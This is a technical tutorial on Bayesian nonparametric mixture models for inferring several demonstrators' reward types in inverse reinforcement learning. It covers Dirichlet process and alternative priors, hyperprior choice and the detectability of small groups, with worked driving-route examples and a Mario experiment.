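# Bayesian nonparametric mixtures for an unknown number of demonstrator reward types

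## Background: inferring rewards from several unlabelled demonstrators

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants from what they do. Given a record of behaviour and a model of the surroundings, the analyst looks for a reward function (a numerical score for situations or actions) under which the behaviour makes sense. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern problem to Stuart Russell in 1998 and an older version, inverse optimal control, to Kalman in 1964. Engineers have since applied inverse reinforcement learning to robotics, autonomous driving and navigation in Google Maps.

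Demonstrations often come from several people who want different things, but most methods for inferring rewards assume one demonstrator, or several who all want the same thing. A Bayesian nonparametric mixture is a statistical model that instead treats the demonstrations as the product of several reward functions. It does not need labels showing which demonstrations share a reward function, and it does not fix the number of reward functions in advance.

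A demonstrator is a person or agent whose behaviour is recorded. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, and a demonstrator may supply several. A reward type is a group of trajectories or demonstrators that share one reward function in the model.

### Rewards, policies and imperfect choice

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a formal description of a problem in which an agent makes a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

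The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that someone can expect who takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over next actions a′. Solving this equation for a given reward is called planning. Planning usually takes most of the computation, because each candidate reward needs its own solution.

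Going backwards, from behaviour to reward, rarely gives a single answer. A reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour at all optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew a process with four states in which a high reward at any one of three of them would explain the same policy. Their response was to stop looking for the one right reward and compute a probability distribution over rewards instead. The analyst starts from a prior p(R) and updates it on the recorded actions, with this probability for each action:

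P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in state s. This is the Boltzmann, or softmax, model of choice. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices favour higher-valued actions: at zero the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. (Its inverse is the temperature, a name borrowed from physics.) Multiplying over all the recorded state-action pairs gives the likelihood of the data D, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

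p(R | D) ∝ p(R) × Π P(a | s, R)

The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same for every candidate reward. The product form depends on Ramachandran and Amir's explicit assumptions that the demonstrator is pursuing the reward, not exploring, and that the policy stays the same over time. For the prior, they suggest a flat distribution if the analyst has no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution if most states probably matter little, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals.

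Suppose a driver can get to work by the motorway, the main road or the coast road. The problem has one state and three actions and ends with the choice, so Q equals the reward. Motorway lovers have rewards (2, 0, 0) for these routes and coast lovers have (0, 0, 2). With β = 1, a motorway lover takes the motorway with probability e²/(e² + 1 + 1), about 0.79, and each of the other routes with probability about 0.11. Motorway lovers therefore take another route roughly one morning in five. With β = 3, they would do so about one morning in two hundred. Rewards of (5, 3, 3) would produce the same choice probabilities as (2, 0, 0), because adding a constant to every Q in a state doesn't change them, so no amount of data could distinguish the two.

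### One reward fitted to a mixed pool

Choi and Kim (2012) observe in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* that analysts often collect data from many agents together, that each agent may supply very little, and that even a single agent's reward can change with the situation.

Suppose half the drivers prefer the motorway and half prefer the coast road, but nobody recorded who made which trip. About 45% of trips then go by motorway, 45% by the coast road and 11% by the main road. At β = 1, the single reward that best fits these shares is roughly (1.43, 0, 1.43) for the motorway, main road and coast road. It reproduces the shares perfectly, but it describes a driver who is indifferent between the motorway and the coast road, and no driver in the population is. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning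 with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, call the result of pooling "an average that represents nobody", although the fitted reward here differs from the average of the two groups' rewards, which is (1, 0, 1).

The pooled reward matches the share of drivers on each route, but it gets other predictions wrong. If the coast road closes for repairs, it predicts that 81% of drivers will take the motorway. The true figure is 69%, because the drivers who prefer the coast split evenly between the two remaining routes. The pooled reward also gives a 41% chance that a driver takes the same route on two days, when the true chance is 64%. Repeated trips like these make the types detectable. If every driver supplied one trip and the available routes never changed, the pooled reward would fit exactly as well as the true two-group model, and no method could discover that there were two groups.

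The same problem arises in work on language models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a finding by Dumoulin and colleagues that a model trained on one rater who likes both short and long texts, but not medium ones, behaves very differently from a model trained on two raters who each like one extreme. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule for a choice between two options, cannot in general represent a mixture of such models. They also show that pooling can rank the wrong option first. In their example, a third of hypothetical readers strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but a single model fitted to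 the pooled comparisons ranks them first. This is because the fit depends on how often an option wins rather than how strongly readers prefer it, and medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative.

A small experiment also supports sorting demonstrations by reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) had a person imitate four styles of driving in a highway simulator, ranging from a safe driver to one who hit every car and did not mind leaving the road. The learner was then given a new trajectory in one of these styles and had to drive well by the standards of that style. It drove better when it sorted the earlier trajectories by reward than when it treated them all as the work of one expert or ignored them.

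### Separate rewards under a common prior

The opposite mistake is to fit a reward to each trajectory separately, ignoring everyone else's data, and then look for clusters among the results. Choi and Kim point out that one trajectory may hold too little information for a reliable fit. For example, the reward that best explains a single trip by the coast road is infinitely large for the coast, so the prior determines any finite estimate.

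*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration m its own reward function, drawn from a common prior that is itself unknown. The analyst puts a second prior on the common prior and learns the common prior from all the demonstrations at once. Data from many drivers then makes the estimate for a driver with few trips more stable. In tests on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each reward, this model improved as demonstrations accumulated, while a sampler that assumed one common reward slowly got worse.

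The method does not group demonstrators into types. When the common prior is a smooth distribution, the chance that two demonstrators share exactly the same reward is zero, so there are as many distinct rewards as demonstrations. This may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions about each driver, but finding out whether the town has two kinds of driver or five requires a prior that gives drivers a nonzero chance of sharing the same reward.

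### Mixtures with a given number of types

A finite mixture allows this directly. It has K reward functions r_1, …, r_K with weights ρ_1, …, ρ_K that sum to one. Each trajectory comes from one of them, and the probability of its actions is

P(D_i) = Σ ρ_k Π P(a | s, r_k)

with the sum over the K types and the product over the state-action pairs in trajectory i. If the analyst knew which trajectory belonged to which type, fitting would reduce to K ordinary problems of inverse reinforcement learning. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues dealt with the missing labels by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method that alternates between two steps until the answer settles.

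In the expectation step, the analyst holds the current rewards fixed and computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each type. This is the type's weight times the probability of the trajectory under the type's reward, rescaled to sum to one across types. In the maximisation step, the analyst holds these membership probabilities fixed and updates each type. The type's new weight is its average membership probability across trajectories, and its new reward is the one that makes the trajectories most likely when each is weighted by its membership probability. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that reward by gradient ascent. They replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth blend of action values so that the likelihood has a gradient everywhere.

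For example, suppose two drivers make ten trips each. Anna goes eight times by motorway and once by each other route, while Ben goes eight times by the coast and once by each other route. We set K to 2 and start with equal weights and small reward guesses of (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). The expectation step assigns Anna to the motorway type and Ben to the coast type, each with probability 0.97. The maximisation step then moves the motorway type's reward to about (2.05, 0, 0.19), where the 0.19 arises because Ben's trips still count slightly towards that type. After one more round, the memberships are nearly certain and the motorway type's reward settles at (2.08, 0, 0), close to the true (2, 0, 0).

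EM converges to a local maximum of the likelihood, which may not be the highest, so the result depends on the starting guesses. It also returns as many types as the analyst asks for. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles, where one expert walked around the puddles and another ignored them. They had twelve trajectories and set the number of types, K, to 5 "to allow some flexibility in clustering". The algorithm separated the two experts correctly but produced two distinct policies and three copies, and the researchers themselves identified the five clusters as two types. The likelihood alone can't determine K, because an extra type can always copy an existing one, so the best achievable fit never gets worse as K grows.

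Fixed-K mixtures are still used. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues (2020), who used EM to sort students into subtypes from records of their behaviour. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) also starts from a finite set of K rewards and Boltzmann choices, though it assigns a reward to each step, so a demonstrator can change aims during a demonstration.

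### Letting the data set the number of types

A nonparametric mixture lets the analyst infer K instead of choosing it. The prior gives some probability to every way of grouping the demonstrators by reward type, from one type shared by all to a separate type for each. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the groupings under which the records were likely. The resulting probabilities for the groupings also give a probability for each possible number of types.

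The Bayesian calculation can group demonstrators together, even though more types always allow a closer fit, because it averages over all the rewards a type might have, whereas EM takes the best one. Each extra type needs its own draw from the prior, and most draws would fit badly. Suppose that a new type is equally likely to have a reward of 2 for any one of the three routes and 0 for the others. If two drivers both have Anna's record, the data are three times as probable when they share a type, since the motorway reward has to be drawn only once. For Anna and Ben, the data are about 200,000 times as probable under two separate types. Observations determine the grouping only when each demonstrator has supplied enough of them. With only one trip each, the ratio stays below two to one whether the drivers chose the same route or different ones, so the answer depends mostly on the prior on groupings.

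Choi and Kim built the first version of the reward mixture that uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over discrete distributions with infinitely many possible reward functions. Any finite set of trajectories uses only a few of these functions. Their method assumes that the reward stays fixed within a trajectory, but it does not require knowing how many agents there were or which agent produced which trajectory. In the same year, Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a closely related prior to divide the individual state-action pairs of a demonstration among simple subgoals, such as reaching a particular square, so their groups are stages of a task rather than types of demonstrator.

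Newer work still starts from Choi and Kim's model, and Katupilla and Lakshminath build directly on it. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) gives the main reason it has not displaced the alternatives: Bayesian methods can infer K, which EM and most deep-learning methods need beforehand, but they need much more computation, and few researchers have made them work with continuous states and actions.

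## Setting the prior on the number and sizes of types

A model that infers the number of types needs a prior probability for every way of grouping the demonstrators. The Dirichlet process provides one. Its base distribution, G0, is the prior for each type's reward function, and its concentration parameter, α, is a positive number that controls how readily new types appear. In Choi and Kim's model, G0 is a product of independent normal distributions, one for each reward weight. Their model groups trajectories, but the same formulas apply to grouping demonstrators.

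### Three descriptions of the Dirichlet process

Teh's *Dirichlet Process* describes the process as a distribution over distributions. Each draw, G, is itself a probability distribution, in this case over reward functions. For the drivers in the earlier example, G would describe which rewards exist in the town and what share of drivers has each. Thomas Ferguson's formal definition from 1973 treats G as a random measure, meaning a random assignment of probability to regions. If the space of reward functions is divided into any finite number of regions A_1, …, A_m, the probabilities that G gives to these regions must follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αG0(A_1), …, αG0(A_m). The Dirichlet distribution is the standard distribution for shares that add up to one.

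On average, G gives a region A the same probability as G0. The variance of that probability is G0(A)(1 − G0(A))/(α + 1), so a larger α keeps G closer to G0. If G0 puts a third of its probability on rewards that favour the coast road, then the share of coast lovers in the town averages a third for any α. The standard deviation of that share is 0.33 at α = 1 and 0.07 at α = 50.

The stick-breaking construction shows what such a G looks like. Take a stick of length one and break off a random fraction v_1 of it, then a fraction v_2 of what remains, and so on without end. Each fraction comes from a Beta(1, α) distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + α). The pieces are the weights of the components:

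w_k = v_k × (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2) … (1 − v_{k−1})

Each component also gets its own reward function, drawn independently from G0. At α = 1, the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so a few components usually hold most of the population. At α = 5, the first three are 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12. Because G is discrete, two demonstrators can have exactly the same reward function, with probability 1/(1 + α).

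The Chinese restaurant process describes the grouping directly, without using G. It assigns demonstrators to types one at a time. After n demonstrators have been assigned, the next one joins an existing type that has m members with probability m/(n + α), or starts a new type with probability α/(n + α). A new type's reward function is drawn from G0. For example, suppose α = 1 and the first ten drivers consist of six of one type, three of another and one of a third. The eleventh driver joins these types with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and starts a fourth with probability 1/11.

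This rule follows from an ordinary finite mixture. Teh, in *Bayesian Nonparametrics*, remarks that people have rediscovered the Dirichlet process many times as the limit of such mixtures, and Choi and Kim also introduce their model this way. Start with K possible types whose weights have a Dirichlet prior with every parameter equal to α/K. Once n demonstrators have types, with n_k of them in type k, the posterior for the weights is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters n_k + α/K. The probability that the next demonstrator has type k is the mean of the kth weight:

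P(next is type k) = (n_k + α/K) / (n + α)

As K grows, α/K vanishes, so the probability for a type that already has members tends to n_k/(n + α). The probability of any particular empty type goes to zero, but the K − K_n empty types, where K_n is the number of occupied types, together have probability α(1 − K_n/K)/(n + α), which tends to α/(n + α). Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) stress in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* that K is the number of types in the model of the population, while K_n is the number that appear in a particular sample. In a Dirichlet process K is infinite, so any statement about "the number of types" has to be about K_n.

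Multiplying the probabilities for successive arrivals gives the probability of a complete partition into t types with sizes m_1, …, m_t:

P(partition) = α^t × (m_1 − 1)! … (m_t − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]

For three drivers at α = 1, the probability is 1/3 that all share a type, 1/6 that all differ, and 1/6 for each of the three ways to pair two drivers and leave one alone. The formula contains only the sizes of the types, so the order in which drivers arrive doesn't matter, a property called exchangeability.

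### Choosing α

The (i + 1)th demonstrator opens a new type with probability α/(α + i), so the expected number of occupied types is

E[K_n] = Σ α/(α + i), with i running from 0 to n − 1

Under a Dirichlet process prior with concentration α = 1, the expected number of types is about 2.9 for 10 demonstrators, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. At α = 5, it is about 8.5 for only 20 demonstrators. For a large number of demonstrators n, the expected number of types grows like α log n.

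An analyst with a rough guess at the number of types can solve this equation for α. Expecting three types among 20 demonstrators gives an α of about 0.72, and expecting five among 100 gives about 0.95. But fixing α also fixes the uncertainty about the count. At α = 1 and n = 100, the standard deviation of K_n is 1.9, however confident the analyst is in the guess.

A hyperprior, a prior on α itself, loosens this. The usual choice is a Gamma(a, b) distribution with mean a/b. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Lee, 2026) gives a method for finding a and b from a stated mean and spread for the number of types. For example, "between 3 and 10 types among 100, with 80% probability" becomes Gamma(6.82, 4.82). The same range cannot be given 95% probability. That would require the number of types to have a variance of about 3.2, but every prior on α with the same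 expected count of 6.5 gives a variance of at least 4.5.

With a hyperprior, the data can also change α. If the analyst knew the partition, the posterior for α would be

p(α | K_n) ∝ p(α) × α^(K_n) × Γ(α)/Γ(α + n)

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial. Only the number of occupied types matters, not their sizes or rewards. Finding many types raises α, which in turn makes further types more likely. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, notes that a suitable hyperprior can also prevent the overcounting that a fixed α causes as data accumulate.

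Analysts trying to choose a neutral hyperprior can easily choose a bad one. Some set a and b close to zero because the result resembles a flat prior on log α. Vicentini and Jermyn (2025), in *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, prove that the prior probability of a single type goes to one as a and b shrink. With a = b = 0.001, α has a 99% chance of being below 0.01, and at α = 0.01 the chance that 100 demonstrators all share one type is 95%. The limiting prior, proportional to 1/α, does not integrate to a finite number, and the posterior may not either. Vicentini and Jermyn also derive the Jeffreys prior, a standard "objective" choice. It favors too many types, since the prior it implies for K_n is roughly symmetric around n/2, or 50 types among 100 demonstrators.

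Lee calculates that the popular default prior, Gamma(1, 1), gives an expected 4.8 types among 100 units, which looks reasonable. But it also gives a 59% chance that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a type with more than half of the population.

The choice of prior matters most when the data are weak. Lee simulated noisy estimates of a treatment's effect at 100 sites, whose true effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components. Under a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior, the posterior mean number of types was about 1.5 in all three cases. When Lee instead centred the prior on 30 types for the 30-component data, the posterior mean was about 25. In the ten-component case, raising the prior expectation from five to twenty raised the posterior mean from 1.5 to 15. The data contributed little to the count in any of these cases. The estimates for individual sites were much less sensitive to the prior. In real data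 from 79 schools, a change of hyperprior raised the posterior mean number of types from 2.0 to 4.5, but typically moved a school's estimated effect by less than 0.01 standard deviations of pupil achievement. Demonstrators with only a few recorded choices also provide weak data, so an analyst should report the type count under several hyperpriors.

Vicentini and Jermyn object to basing the hyperprior on K_n because the same belief about the count implies a different prior for each sample size. They prefer to start from the stick-breaking weights, which do not depend on n. For example, giving equal probability to α below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2 leads to a Gamma(1.81, 1.04) hyperprior. Lee replies that when the set of units is fixed, an analyst can sensibly ask how many types to expect among them, as long as the analyst also checks what the answer implies about the weights. For a fixed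 panel of demonstrators, Lee's approach seems easier to use, since people find it hard to have opinions about α. If more demonstrators will join later, the analyst should choose the hyperprior once and keep it.

### Why the types are unequal

A prior that matches an analyst's beliefs about the number of types often conflicts with their beliefs about the types' sizes. In Lee's example, an analyst expects about five types among 50 units, with moderate uncertainty. The hyperprior that matches this expectation gives a randomly chosen unit a 50% chance of belonging to a majority type. Lowering that chance to 40% raises the expected number of types to 5.9. A Dirichlet process has only one parameter for both the number of types and their sizes, so it can't easily represent a belief in a few types of similar size.

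The inequality arises because a new demonstrator joins an existing type with probability proportional to the type's size, so large types tend to grow further. This is called the rich-get-richer property. Miller and Harrison (2013) show in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* that, for a given number of types, the probability of sizes m_1, …, m_t is proportional to 1/(m_1 × … × m_t), whatever the value of α. For 100 demonstrators in two types, this gives a 45% chance that the smaller type has five members or fewer and only an 8% chance that both have at least 40. The inequality also appears in the expected number of types with exactly m members, which Wallach, Dicker and colleagues (2010) give as α/m for large samples in *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering*.

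The Dirichlet process assumes that types have unequal sizes, even if the analyst has no reason to. Unequal sizes are sometimes realistic, since a town may well have one common reason for choosing a route and several rare ones. But a very small type in the results may come from the prior.

Lee and Sang (2022), in *Why the Rich Get Richer?*, show that the rich-get-richer property is hard to avoid. They study priors in which the probability of a partition is a product of one factor for each type's size and one factor for the number of types. They also require projectivity, which means that removing a demonstrator leaves the prior for the others unchanged. They prove that every such prior gives unequal partitions at least as much probability as more equal ones with the same number of types. A prior that favours equal sizes therefore lacks either the product form or projectivity.

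### Alternatives to the Dirichlet process

The Pitman–Yor process makes the sizes more unequal. It has a concentration parameter, usually written θ, and a second parameter, the discount σ, between 0 and 1. With k types present among n demonstrators, the next demonstrator joins a type of m members with probability (m − σ)/(n + θ) and opens a new one with probability (θ + kσ)/(n + θ). Setting σ to zero gives the Dirichlet process. Subtracting σ hardly changes the probability of joining a type with 80 members, but when σ = 0.5 it halves the probability of joining a type with one member. Each existing type also makes a new one more likely, so the number of types grows like a power of n instead of its logarithm. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the expected numbers of types for 10, 100 and 1,000 demonstrators are 5.4, 20.7 and 69. Of the 20.7 types expected for 100 demonstrators, 11.3 have a single member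 on average. This prior would suit a population with many idiosyncratic people.

Under the uniform process, the next demonstrator joins each of the k existing types with probability 1/(k + θ), regardless of the type's size, and starts a new type with probability θ/(k + θ). Wallach and colleagues prove that the expected number of types among n demonstrators grows like √(2θn), and their simulations suggest that types of all sizes are about equally common. They compared the two priors on 1,200 abstracts of carbon nanotechnology patents, fitting a model of word use to 1,000 and predicting the other 200. The uniform process gave better predictions at every concentration they tried and produced more groups.

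The drawback is that the probability of a partition now depends on the order of arrival. Wallach and colleagues found that reordering the patents changed a partition's log probability less than switching to another plausible partition did, but this may not hold for small groups of demonstrators. With θ = 1, for example, 100 people could all share one type, or five of them could have a separate type. If the five arrive last, the second partition is about a fifth as probable as the first. If they arrive first, it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ times as probable, because each of the 94 people who follow the first member of the large type chooses between two existing types instead of one. Panels of demonstrators seldom have a meaningful order, so this dependence is a serious defect.

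Lee and Sang offer two other options. Their balance-neutral prior keeps exchangeability and projectivity, and gives equal probability to all partitions with the same number of types. It amounts to drawing a number of components at random and giving each an equal share of the population. Their balance-seeking priors favour equal sizes but give up projectivity, so the prior for the first 100 demonstrators changes when another arrives. They tested these priors by trying to work out which of 4,116 survey records from 1,000 people belonged to the same person. A balance-seeking prior led to an estimate of 952 people and missed fewer true matches, while a prior that favoured unequal sizes led to an estimate of 1,059 and made fewer false matches. Balance-seeking priors suit record matching because nobody has hundreds of records in a short survey. Reward types have no similar limit on their size,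 and an analyst who wants to assign new demonstrators to types later needs projectivity.

A mixture of finite mixtures is probably the more useful alternative for demonstrators. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, define it in these steps:

1. Draw the number of components K from any prior p(K) on the positive integers.
2. Draw the K weights from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters all equal a constant γ.
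3. Draw a reward function for each component from G0, and assign each demonstrator to a component according to the weights.

The difference from the finite mixture that leads to the Dirichlet process is that γ stays the same as K increases, whereas α/K shrinks and leaves most components with almost no weight. The probability of a partition into t types is

P(partition) = V_n(t) × Π γ(γ + 1) … (γ + m_j − 1)

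where the product runs over the types and

V_n(t) = Σ p(K) × K(K − 1) … (K − t + 1) / [γK(γK + 1) … (γK + n − 1)]

with the sum over K. This again gives a simple rule for arrivals, in which the pull of an existing type is m + γ. The analyst can state beliefs about the number of types through p(K) and beliefs about their sizes through γ. With γ = 1, all ways of dividing 100 people between two occupied types are equally likely in terms of size. The smaller type then has five members or fewer with probability 10%, compared with 45% under the Dirichlet process, and both types have at least 40 members with probability 21% instead of 8%.

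### Whether a small group can be detected

The partition probabilities also show how much data it takes to find a small type. Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers love the motorway and five particular people love the coast road. Under the Dirichlet process, the prior odds of giving those five their own type, compared with one type for everybody, are

α × 4! × 94! / 99!

At α = 1, this is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹. The natural logarithm is −19.7, so the choices of these five people must favour the split by at least 19.7 nats. (A nat is a unit of evidence on the natural-log scale, and each one multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.)

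These odds are very low, even though the expected number of groups of five under the prior is 0.2, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five people out of 100 and the prior has to divide its probability among them. Of the 19.7 nats, 18.1 come from identifying which five people belong together, and only 1.6 come from the rarity of groups of that size. Lee and Sang make the general point that the posterior depends on the probability of each individual partition, not on the total for all partitions with the same sizes. An analyst who starts with no idea who the five people are therefore can't avoid most of this penalty.

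We can convert nats into recorded choices using the earlier example. With β = 1, drivers take their favourite road with probability 0.79 and each other road with probability 0.11. Each trip by the coast therefore adds 2 nats in favour of the coast reward, each trip by the motorway subtracts 2, and the main road adds nothing. A true coast lover's trips add 2 × (0.79 − 0.11), or about 1.36 nats each on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how quickly data from one can be told apart from data from the other.

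Each trip that all five people make adds 6.8 nats, so they need 2.9 trips each to reach 19.7. The new type's reward function must also be drawn from G0, which raises the requirement. If G0 gives equal probability to loving each of the three roads, the coast reward has probability 1/3, which adds 1.1 nats and brings the requirement to 3.1 trips each. A G0 spread over many more rewards would add more. The evidence also varies by chance, so three trips each are enough to favour the split only about half the time. This rises to roughly 85% with four trips and 97% with five.

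These figures come from an easy case, in which the preferences are opposite and the analyst knows β. If the five people instead loved the motorway half as much as everyone else, with rewards of (1, 0, 0) rather than (2, 0, 0), each trip would supply only 0.11 nats. They would then need about 35 trips each, plus more to justify adding a new reward. But if everyone had β = 3, one coast lover's trip would supply almost 6 nats on average, and a single trip each would usually be enough. The size of the population matters less. Finding five people among 1,000 takes 31 nats, or about 4.8 trips each. Changing α has even less effect, since raising it from 1 to 5 reduces the evidence needed by 1.6 nats, a quarter of a trip per person.

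The Pitman–Yor process produces many small groups, but it can make a particular small group less likely. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the prior odds of splitting off one particular person rise from 1/99 to about 1/66, while the odds for the group of five fall from 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹. The table gives the prior penalty for groups of various sizes and the average number of trips per person needed to overcome it, including the 1.1 nats for the new reward.

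| Size of group, out of 100 | Dirichlet process, α = 1: nats | Trips each | Pitman–Yor, θ = 1, σ = 0.5: nats | Trips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 3.1 | 20.6 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 32.7 | 2.5 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 1.9 | 52.0 | 2.0 |

The discount makes it easier to open a new type but harder to add members to it. The first member has a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, but the second has 0.5 instead of 1, the third 1.5 instead of 2, and so on. With these weights, the discount favors a new type only if it has a single member. Larger new types do better when the population already has several types, because each existing type adds 0.5 to the weight for opening another. With six types already present, splitting five people from a type of 100 lowers the prior probability less under this Pitman–Yor prior than under the Dirichlet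 process.

Priors that favour equal sizes make small groups harder to find. Given two types, the log prior probability under a mixture of finite mixtures with γ = 1 is 2.3 nats lower than under the Dirichlet process for a group of one, 0.7 nats lower for a group of five, and 0.5 nats higher for a group of twenty. Lee and Sang's balance-neutral prior penalises small groups much more heavily, because it treats the two types as equal halves of the population, which makes a division into 95 and 5 extremely unlikely. If one component and two components are equally probable beforehand, separating the five coast lovers takes 69 nats of evidence, or about ten trips from each of them.

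## Deciding what to cluster: trajectories, people or populations

The evidence calculations above assigned each driver one type and combined the evidence from that driver's trips. Choi and Kim's model instead assigns a type to each trajectory, without using the demonstrator's identity. An analyst who knows the demonstrators' identities has to choose between these approaches, and that decision can matter more than the choice of α.

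### One label per trajectory or one per person

Suppose that demonstrator j supplies trajectories D_j1, D_j2 and so on, and that type k has weight w_k and reward function r_k. With one label per trajectory, the probability of demonstrator j's whole record is

P(D_j) = Π_i Σ_k w_k P(D_ji | r_k)

With one label per demonstrator, it is

P(D_j) = Σ_k w_k Π_i P(D_ji | r_k)

The two likelihoods differ only in the order of the sum over types and the product over trajectories. With trajectory labels, the model draws a new type from the population for each trajectory, so once the weights and rewards are known, a driver's trip yesterday gives no information about the same driver's trip today. With demonstrator labels, all of a driver's trajectories share one reward function.

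Suppose that motorway lovers and coast lovers are equally common and β = 1. A trip by the coast road is e², or 7.4, times as probable under the coast reward as under the motorway reward, so after one such trip the probability that the driver loves the coast is 88%. A trip by the main road leaves it at 50%. Guessing a driver's type from one trip would be wrong about 16% of the time. Now suppose a driver makes six trips by the coast, two by the motorway and two by the main road. Together, these ten trips are e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable under the coast reward as under the motorway reward. If every driver makes ten trips, guessing a driver's type from all ten would be wrong only about 0.3% of the time.

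If each trip has its own label, six trips in the same record probably belong to the coast type, two probably belong to the motorway type and two could be either. This makes the driver seem to keep changing preferences, even though a coast lover with β = 1 takes another road on about one trip in five.

If each trajectory is a single choice, giving each trajectory its own type label makes the types undetectable no matter how many trips each driver makes, just as in the earlier case of one trip per driver. Longer trajectories lose less information because the probabilities of the actions within a trajectory are still multiplied together, and forty informative steps may be enough to identify a type.

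The choice of unit also changes how many types the prior implies. If 100 drivers make ten trips each, the expected number of types under a Dirichlet process with α = 1 is 5.2 when clustering drivers and 7.5 when clustering trips. The weight of each type can change too. If half the drivers prefer coastal routes and drive three times as often as the rest, the coastal type accounts for half of the drivers but three quarters of the trips.

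Trajectory labels are right when nobody recorded the demonstrators' identities, as Choi and Kim assume, or when goals change from one episode to the next. If each person's preferences are stable, it is better to label demonstrators. Trajectory labels leave it unclear what a type represents because, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf note, separate demonstrations may come from one expert attempting different tasks or from different experts attempting the same task. For example, a model that ignores identities can't distinguish a town with two kinds of driver from a town where every driver alternates between two driving styles.

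Most reward mixtures nevertheless assign reward types to individual trajectories. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) uses a Dirichlet process to do this, as do Katupilla and Lakshminath, whose simulations had ten trajectories of each type. In *TRAIL-IRL* (2026), Zhu, Fang and Zheng cluster 140 bird-years from 79 white storks separately, although they cite evidence that adult storks changed migration strategy in only 3 of 113 year-to-year transitions.

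### A test case with four Mario players

One of Choi and Kim's experiments shows what can happen when several trajectories come from the same person and the model doesn't use that fact. They recorded three trajectories from each of four people playing a version of the video game *Mario Bros.* All four tried to reach the end of the level, but the expert also collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and "speedy Gonzales" avoided both.

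The reward was a weighted sum of eight yes-or-no features:

- reaching the end of the level
- getting killed
- killing an enemy
- collecting a coin
- taking damage from an enemy
- facing a wall
- moving right
- moving left

The game has too many states for ordinary planning, and Choi and Kim had a simulator but no explicit transition probabilities. They therefore used relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which needs no model of the environment. To interpret the learned rewards, they had a simulated player pursue each one in 20 randomly chosen levels, planning a few steps ahead.

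The method sorted the twelve trajectories into five types:

| Type | Trajectories | Reward for killing an enemy | Reward for a coin | Average enemies killed | Average coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three from the expert, one from the coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
| 2 | Two from the coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | Two from the enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
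| 4 | One from the enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | Three from speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

Choi and Kim count one error, the coin collector's trajectory that was assigned to the expert's type. But if the aim is to recover the four players, splitting the enemy killer's trajectories between types is also an error. The adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between partitions that is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement, is 0.63. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' expectation-maximisation method did worse, even after 100 restarts. It used only three types whether it was allowed four or eight, and its index is 0.33 in both cases.

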